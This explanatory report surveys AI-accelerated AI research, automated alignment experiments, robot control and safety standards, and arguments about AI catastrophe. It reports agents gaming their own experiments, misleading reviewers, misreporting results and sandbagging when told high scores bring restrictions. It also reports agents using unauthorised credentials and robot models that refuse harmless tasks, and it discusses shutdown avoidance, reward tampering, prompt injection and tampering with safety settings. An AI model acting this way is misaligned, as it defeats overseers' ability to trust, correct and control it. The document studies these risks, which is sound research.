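Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers than METR's estimate. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which it says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree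 with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

### Whether the research feeds on itself

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, each improvement could speed up the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this could happen extremely quickly and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. Her argument starts from how much faster researchers must already be working.

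A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each has contributed half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast:

0.5 (compute) + 0.5 × 3 (algorithms) = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work. Tripling the rate with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that researchers are now sped up perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. This is close to what Anthropic's staff said in the polls.

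The same model also gives a reason to expect limits. Ten times the work has brought only about twice the progress. To double the rate of algorithmic discovery again, researchers would need four times as much work, unless they also had more computing power for experiments. Slow experiments also limit progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But as Brinsa points out, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

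People who expect faster progress reply that better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If a new method can train an equally good model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. METR's findings give this reply some support, because progress at Anthropic sped up without a matching speed-up in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

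People also still do essential parts of the work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon could. METR's data fit a lasting change in the pace of progress better than a one-time jump. But one year of data is too little to distinguish a pace that has doubled and then stays steady from the very different case of one that keeps rising.

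### Claude as a safety researcher

Faster progress in capability leaves less time for safety research unless AI speeds up safety research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether it can in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power seeking and obeying prompt injections. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the failure out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

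An agent began each trial by reading a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far. It then wrote a short paper describing its method, before it had any results that might lead it to change that description. A second copy of Claude checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. After the training run, separate software tested the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score for the other agents to see. The trials continued for up to 48 hours.

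The score is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the score on even one benchmark does not improve.

The agents improved the target benchmarks for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours devising methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had no chance to revise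 the ideas they submitted, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

A smaller experiment came closer to one model training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

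### Whether a better score means a safer model

The main study gives good evidence that the models' behaviour changed beyond the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested the models with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents new conversations to provoke bad behaviour. They did not use the Petri results to choose between methods, but the trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure. Using several benchmarks was important, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

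The evidence from the Opus 4.8 experiment is weaker because Petri was the target, so some of the 65% may come from fitting the audit. In the main study, Claude did the research and the checking, and Petri used Claude models as both questioner and judge, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have passed through every stage.

Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the detailed results do not support this. For each of the ten failures, the best method lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, and in five cases the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. All ten passed because the check rejected only drops large enough to distinguish from chance, about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be noise, but chance is a less likely explanation for all ten, although the experiments shared five starting models and so were not fully independent.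 A user who needs a model to follow safety instructions could be worse off with one of the modified models.

A higher score is therefore evidence that a model misbehaves less in situations like those in the tests. It provides little evidence about failures too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do before release. They expect the hardest failures to appear only during work lasting days, where each test takes a long time. Progress on these failures could then fall behind progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get.

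### Agents that game their own experiments

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a program that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the program edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This did little harm, and anyone who read the code could see the edit.

More recent agents have tampered with the evidence as well. Anthropic has found Claude extracting the answers to a test from a remote service and reporting only its best results. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to get cheats past scoring software. In the ten-failure study, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery".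 In ten, the agent created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Some trials involved more than one kind of cheating.

None of the 39 became a method that the study reported, and only one, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

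## Controlling robots

An agent that directs a robot exerts force on objects and sometimes on people, whereas an agent that experiments on AI systems changes only code and data. Several layers of software and machinery usually turn the model's output into movement, and they work at very different speeds.

### The layers between a model and a motor

In a typical design, a planner breaks a request like "clear the table" into steps such as going to the table, picking up the cup and carrying it to the sink. A movement controller turns each step into a path for the arm and uses sensor data to correct the path many times a second. Motor drives supply the current that turns each joint. Separate safety functions detect people, excessive speed or force, and bring the machine to a safe state regardless of commands from the planner and controller.

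A language model can act as the planner even if it takes seconds to decide, but the controller must react faster to keep the robot from dropping a cup. Engineers can program the controller by hand or train it on examples. Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom in these models to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. Combining the planner and the controller in one network removes a point at which other software could check the plan before the robot moves.

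*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes how the robot maker Neuromeka automated a job on its electric-motor production line while keeping the layers of control separate. An ordinary program decides the order of the steps. The robot repeats fixed motions for steps that don't vary and uses learned controllers only for those that do, such as threading a floppy cable through a hole with less than a millimetre to spare. A laser sensor and a neural network monitor the area for people. The robot slows when something enters an outer zone and stops when it enters an inner one.

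The robot made 108 motors in just over five hours without a fence, and 322 of its 324 cable operations succeeded. In the two failures, the software that detects a finished insertion triggered too early, so the program moved on with a loose cable. This is good evidence that the robot can do the job but weak evidence that it is safe, because a worker approached it only 20 to 25 times, once every 12 to 15 minutes, to load or unload parts. Even if none of those approaches led to a collision, the true rate could still be one in ten.

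### What physical action changes

A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so doubling its speed quadruples the energy it can hit someone with. It can hit people who never chose to use it, such as visitors or children, and nobody can undo an injury.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects several incidents. In July 2025 a Unitree H1 humanoid robot lost control during testing and damaged equipment. A former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleges in a lawsuit that its humanoids can hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, so its planner made it pull over when it should have stayed still.

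Pulling over is usually the cautious choice, and the taxi's planner made a reasonable decision for the situation described to it, but the description was wrong. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues more generally that a decision can seem sensible when described in words and still be physically unsafe, because safety depends on shapes, motion and context that the words leave out.

### Project Fetch

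Anthropic has twice tested how well its models can operate an unfamiliar robot alone or help people use one. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first trial, held in August 2025. Eight Anthropic employees, none experienced with robots, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team without it. The teams first drove the robots with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robots, read data from the video and laser sensors, and write a control program. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

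The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where incorrect advice online misled the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself.

The trial also nearly caused an accident. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. People had made the arithmetic mistake, and the command was valid.

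In 2025 Anthropic also tested whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck trying to connect to the robot. A second report called *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task.

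| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four tasks and one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was extremely fast at the software work but still could not fetch the ball, the task that depended most on physical contact. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. To bring the ball back, the robot has to detect when it drifts, relate the drift to the last push and adjust the next one. The volunteers could do this by hand, and a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program it.

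Three trials are enough to show that the model was much faster than these two teams, because its times varied little compared with the 37-fold gap. They are weaker evidence about people in general, since each condition had only one team of beginners, and very weak evidence about reliability. By the earlier calculation for clean records, three trials without a failure or an accident cannot rule out a 63% rate of either.

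The trials also don't show how the model would behave without supervision. Ilie and colleagues do not report whether the researcher ever refused a command. Approval is a weaker safeguard for a robot than it may appear, because the command "walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds" is worded the same whether the nearest table is four metres away or ten, so the person approving it has to check the room as well as the screen.

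### Results from late 2026

General models have improved quickly at controlling robots since then. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had painted a good likeness of the bridge by its fifth attempt.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a simulated test from November, is the closest successor to Project Fetch. Each model controls a humanoid robot with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. The model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal without trouble,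 and Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But handling objects was still much harder than planning. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with a single item of laundry in the washing machine.

Results on real robots are also improving. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the AI data company Toloka. When the model controlled the robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Limiting the model to a list of ready-made movements is safer, because a fixed list is easier to check, but it then succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test. Controlling the robot from camera images cost about $5 per attempt and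 needed adjustments because the model responded slowly.

General models now beat systems designed for robots on some tests but not others. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated system. In three months, the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated contest in which four leading general models followed instructions better than dedicated systems but were worse than the best dedicated system at opening doors and pouring. Noisy images lowered every model's score. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until someone told it to use the handles. The contest used slightly older models than those at the top of Playground's index,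 which may partly explain why the results differ. Playground says that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks are unsolved.

### How far a robot must stay from a person

A common safety function, called speed and separation monitoring, stops a robot before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + M

where vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, B is how far it travels while stopping, and M is a margin. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) divides the margin into three parts: how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, the error in the person's measured position, and the error in the robot's.

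In the table's example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The last column adds a model that takes two seconds to decide whether to stop.

| Part of the distance | Ordinary safety function | With a two-second model |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84 m |
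| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 2.1 = 2.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **6.29 m** |

A robot that must stop whenever someone comes within 6.29 metres can do little work in most rooms while people are present. The model can still plan slowly if a sensor and a simple, fast controller handle the stopping. Using a faster model to stop the robot would reduce the distance, but engineers would also have to show that the model is reliable enough. Robot safety functions have usually had to meet a performance level called PL d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can support such a figure with data on how often components fail, but they have no comparable method for a language model.

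The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 to supplement its robot standards. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-2, moved the separation formulas into its Annex L. ISO (2025) labels this annex normative, so an installation that relies on this method must follow the annex to conform to the standard.

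A related standard, ISO 13855, sets the walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A person running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres while the robot in the example reacted and stopped, almost twice the 0.64 metres that the calculation allows. Designers can leave more room without stopping the robot too often by slowing it first. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows steadily as a person crosses an outer zone, and stops when the person reaches an inner one.

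It is harder to protect people from walking robots than from fixed ones. A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over and may hit someone, so switching it off is not always safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride, and that it may be walking towards the person. The study could give only a worst-case separation distance based on measurements, which it does not present as certified. ISO (2024) has added a method to ISO 13855 for calculating separation distances around mobile machines.

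### What a safety function cannot judge

Speed and separation monitoring uses distances, speeds and times, so it does not account for what the robot is holding. Another safety function limits how hard a robot can press on a person, with separate limits for 29 regions of the body. This works for a smooth, rounded gripper, where a force of 50 newtons is harmless when spread over five square centimetres of padding. If the gripper holds a knife, the same force acts on a blade edge with perhaps a five-hundredth of that area, and the pressure is 500 times as high.

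The standard deals with this by requiring a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a particular application can be shown to be safe around people. To illustrate this, ISO compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The approach assumes that someone knows in advance what the robot will handle. But a general-purpose robot may handle tissues in one request and a hot pan in the next, so an assessment made at installation cannot cover everything it will do.

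A robot can cause harm without moving dangerously. A robot that brings a patient the wrong medicine can move slowly, keep its distance and put the pills down gently. A robot that locks a door makes the same movement whether it is securing a shop at night or trapping someone inside. To prevent these harms, the model or a person has to understand the situation, because no safety function can.

Such cases are most likely in homes and hospitals, which the industrial standard does not cover. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where only working adults are allowed near the robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its exclusions include medical robots, household products and service robots for the public. Other rules, including the EU Machinery Regulation, apply to many of these machines.

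### Testing models' judgement of physical danger

Researchers have started to test whether models can make these judgements. The most recent large test is from November 2026. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images showing a robot at work. For each task, the model had to choose a response:

- go ahead;
- refuse;
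- ask a question;
- go ahead with precautions;
- recover from a failure (sequences only);
- hand over to a person (sequences only).

A model passed only if it chose the right response, identified the hazard and proposed a workable next action. For example, if a robot was about to hand someone a knife blade-first, the model had to identify the blade's direction as the hazard and propose a safe way to proceed.

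| Result (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, single images | 56.1 | 55.8 | 51.5 | 24.1 |
| Passed, sequences | 61.5 | 57.2 | 52.8 | 26.9 |
| Right type of response, sequences | 72.4 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| Went ahead when it should not have, sequences | 3.4 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 22.1 |
| Restricted a harmless task, sequences | 42.1 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 22.8 |

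The best models perform well below human level. Three experts labelled a sample of the tasks without seeing the reference responses, and their majority vote matched those responses in 94.0% of single-image tasks and 91.7% of sequences.

Most of the leading models' errors were overcautious. Opus 5.5 rarely went ahead when it should not have, but it restricted 42.1% of the harmless sequences and handed 22.2% of fixable failures to a person. Too much caution can become dangerous if people get used to overriding the robot. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, made the opposite mistake, trying to fix the problem itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

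GPT-6 Astra was also better at recognising dangers than at dealing with them. Among the sequences that called for precautions, it failed to propose an adequate way to handle the hazard in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the hazard.

Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on up to 40,000 safety examples, which raised its pass rate on sequences from 13.1% to 27.4% but also made it overcautious. When a person was needed, the trained model always handed over or otherwise avoided attempting its own repair. However, it also handed over 55.6% of fixable failures, up from 7.1%, and restricted 71.9% of harmless sequences. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss this loss of usefulness.

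The test has important limitations. An AI video generator made all the scenes, because staging real dangers would be unsafe, and no robot carried out the answers. A model could also work out some answers from the wording of the task alone. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32.3% of the single-image tasks without seeing the image, compared with 50.3% with the image.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Google DeepMind benchmark, found a similar gap between knowledge and action. Its scenarios were based on injury reports from American hospitals. Given written descriptions, the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but they did worse with video. When they had to point to objects in a picture while obeying a stated limit, such as the weight a robot can lift, they broke the limit in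 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller and faster models generally scored lower, which matters because a robot may need a small model to respond in time.

The benchmark also tested how accurately models could identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres in that time, which is more than the separation distance in the earlier example. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact scores are out of date.

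### Manipulated robots

An attacker can also use prompt injection against a robot, for example through a printed sign that its camera picks up. In the test by Cui and colleagues, the leading models almost never went ahead with openly harmful requests. Opus 5.5 never did, and GPT-6 Astra did in 1.3% of sequences. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small open model designed for robots, went ahead in 83.5%, so the manufacturer's choice of model makes a large difference. But these requests were openly harmful, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a determined attacker, who could ask for steps that each look ordinary.

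An attacker can also bypass the model and break into the robot's control system. Hartmann and colleagues warn that an intruder could reprogram a connected robot or turn off its safety functions. The 2025 standard is the first edition to require an assessment of such threats. It also requires protection for safety settings, including checksums, which are short codes that show whether a setting has changed. The settings need the same protection from the agent that directs the robot. If that agent has access to the factory's network, it might change a stopping distance that slows its work. Agents have already tampered with other controls. Engineers therefore need to prevent the agent from changing the safety settings, in addition to keeping it out of the safety loop.

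## Does combining the three make catastrophe more likely?

Most of the systems described so far had one kind of access and did limited harm. The argument that a system with all three kinds could cause a catastrophe goes well beyond those cases. It has five premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Premise | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Computers, research and robots together let a system act on the world with no person carrying out a step. | Evidence for parts of the chain; a forecast for the whole |
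| 2. The system can gain means that nobody gave it. | Direct evidence on computer networks; a forecast for factories and other large resources |
| 3. Its aims or beliefs can be wrong in ways that testing misses. | Direct evidence on single tasks; theory for lasting aims |
| 4. It could do vast damage before anyone stopped it. | Almost entirely a forecast |
| 5. People will grant such access anyway. | Evidence for computers and research separately; a forecast for all three together |

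Carlsmith (2021) makes a well-known related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The paper considers whether, by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand how power works, and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe versions may be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some unsafe systems may then seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and the problem may grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by this route at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Robots matter in that argument only as one of many routes to power. The five premises above, by contrast, are about combined access to computers, research and robots, and they count vast damage as a catastrophe even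 if humanity recovers.

All five premises have to hold, so modest disagreements about each one can add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). At 50% each, the chance is about 3%. Other routes to catastrophe would add to these figures. For example, a malicious user could supply the harmful aim, which would make premise 3 unnecessary.

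### Acting without human hands

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that when teams of AI agents do research, the scientist's role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. In the Ginkgo project, however, staff still had to prepare materials and watch the machines. A capable enough robot could take over that work, but the best models of late 2026 still can't reliably load a dishwasher.

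An agent may not need robots, however, because it can pay people. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is an online marketplace where agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that, early on, the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. An offer of $40 to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants, but nobody completed the job. A reporter earned nothing in two days on the site, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). More than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February, according to a WIRED count repeated in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, but sign-ups do not measure how much work agents have to offer. The company later wrote on the website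 of the start-up investor Y Combinator that it had live deployments, including a laundromat that an AI manages.

This is weak evidence that agents hire people on a large scale. But an agent with money and an email account can also book an ordinary courier or contractor, and Carlsmith lists promises, persuasion and threats as other ways a system could get people to work for it.

Premise 1 is therefore stricter than the argument needs. A person in the chain is a safeguard only if they understand what the work is for and can refuse it. A courier who carries a sealed box does a step of the work but isn't a safeguard, and an agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent. Hired people still make a project slower and riskier for the system. They leave payment records, they talk, and some get suspicious, as did the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code. A robot would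 do these things only if someone had designed it to.

Such a system also faces a physical limit that neither couriers nor today's robots can remove. It runs on chips that wear out, in data centres that need electricity and repairs. Carlsmith points out that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that manufacturing on this scale is hard to hide. A system with plans lasting years would undermine them by harming the people who keep all this running. This dependence gives some protection against a system that plans carefully, but none against one that has made a mistake or is serving a malicious user, because neither kind of harm requires the system to survive.

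Even the protection against a careful planner would end once robots could do the maintenance, so it matters how fast their numbers could grow. Assume that robots build more robots, that making one takes L hours of work, including its parts and materials, and that each robot works H hours a year. The population then grows at a rate of roughly H/L per year and doubles about every 0.69 × L/H years. The table assumes robots work 6,000 hours a year.

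| Work needed to make one robot | Doubling time | Time to grow from 1 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 12 weeks | 2.3 years |
| 20,000 hours | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 60,000 hours | 6.9 years | 69 years |

The hours are assumptions chosen to show the range, and nobody can measure the true figure until such robots exist. The calculation also leaves out breakdowns and the time needed to open mines, factories and power stations, so growth would be slower than the table shows for any given number of hours. Depending on the hours they assume, people can reasonably expect human industry to remain indispensable for a few years or for most of a lifetime after capable robots arrive.

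### Gaining means it was not given

On computers, agents have already done what premise 2 predicts. In the incidents of 2026, they used credentials, accounts and machines that nobody had authorised them to use. It is still uncertain whether systems would acquire money, factories or political influence in the same way.

Carlsmith distinguishes ordinary misalignment from power-seeking, meaning active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly supply only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town might die, but the harm would go no further. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its planning or resisted operators' attempts to disconnect it.

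The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will probably do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps because these helped them win.

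Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to support an argument for catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Most people pursue some power, few do so by seriously harming others, and hardly any want permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek that kind of control.

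Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals would give an agent reason to seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. One of those three is the best state in three-quarters of the possible rankings of all four, so an agent would do better to avoid shutdown under most possible goals.

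Thorstad's counterexample replaces the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless ones, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around within this set, called Dreamland, but can never leave it. If Dreamland has ten of the 13 states, the best state lies there in 10 out of 13 rankings (77%), so the same reasoning predicts that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably treat Dreamland much like being switched off. The prediction changes only because the diagram is drawn differently, which suggests that counting possible goals is a poor guide to what a real system will do. Training also doesn't pick a system's goals at random.

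Carlsmith responds to such doubts by arguing that restraint depends on circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may therefore seem uninterested in power mainly because it is hard to get. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two, finding some truth in instrumental convergence but doubting that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

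Combining the three kinds of access could bring a system closer to that position, although no current system is near it. Thorstad's objection is persuasive against the claim that most capable systems would try to take over the world. It is weaker against premise 2, which requires only that a system can gain means it was not given, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did to solve a test.

### Errors that testing misses

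*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a theoretical reason why a system could finish training successfully and still have the wrong aim. For example, a system that runs a laboratory might earn a reward whenever a sensor reports clean air. Its developers want clean air, but everything the system has observed also fits a second hypothesis, that the reward depends on the sensor's report. If the system tests this by making the sensor report clean air when the air is dirty, it will still receive the reward. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, so an agent that tries to maximise its reward has an incentive to take control of the sensor.

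More kinds of access give such an agent more ways to do this. With a computer, it might alter the sensor's software. With a robot, it could also put a filter over the sensor or block the door when a technician comes to repair the sensor.

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent could always use more energy and materials to make its reward slightly more secure. According to a University of Oxford summary, a sufficiently advanced agent would, under two assumptions, outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Two of the researchers write, in an article that The Decoder republished, that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

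Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that cares about reward and plans to get as much of it as possible. A real system may work out that tampering would earn a high reward and still not want to tamper, just as someone can know that a drug would feel wonderful and decline to take it. Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem, such as training agents to imitate people or to consider only the near future, but they have concerns about each.

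Thorstad argues that language models are a further reason for doubt. In a well-known thought experiment, people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, and its answer was no, because of the harm. Documented cases of learning the wrong goal often involve much simpler programs, such as one that learned to hoard keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad expects a system trained on nearly every area of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes.

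That is probably true of misunderstandings, but an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a model will do during a long task. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 stated the right rule in its reasoning, then broke it after concluding that the site was probably simulated.

Better tests could in principle catch such errors before release. One obstacle is that models can often recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this awareness as a precondition for the most serious scenarios. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

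Different safety tests also rank models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four tests of agent safety and compared the rankings. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. Some disagreement is reasonable because the tests covered different risks, and a model that refuses criminal requests may still obey instructions hidden in a web page. But a developer who relies on one test learns little about how a model would rank on the others.

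Other errors escape testing because tests are short. When an agent's context fills up during a long task, software may replace the earlier part with a summary, and the summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions that their users had forbidden. A ten-minute test would not fill the context, so it could not reveal this fault.

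Premise 3 is therefore well supported for errors that affect a single task. There is much less evidence that a system could pass every test while holding a dangerous aim that persists across tasks, and such an aim would be hard to find.

### Damage before anyone can stop it

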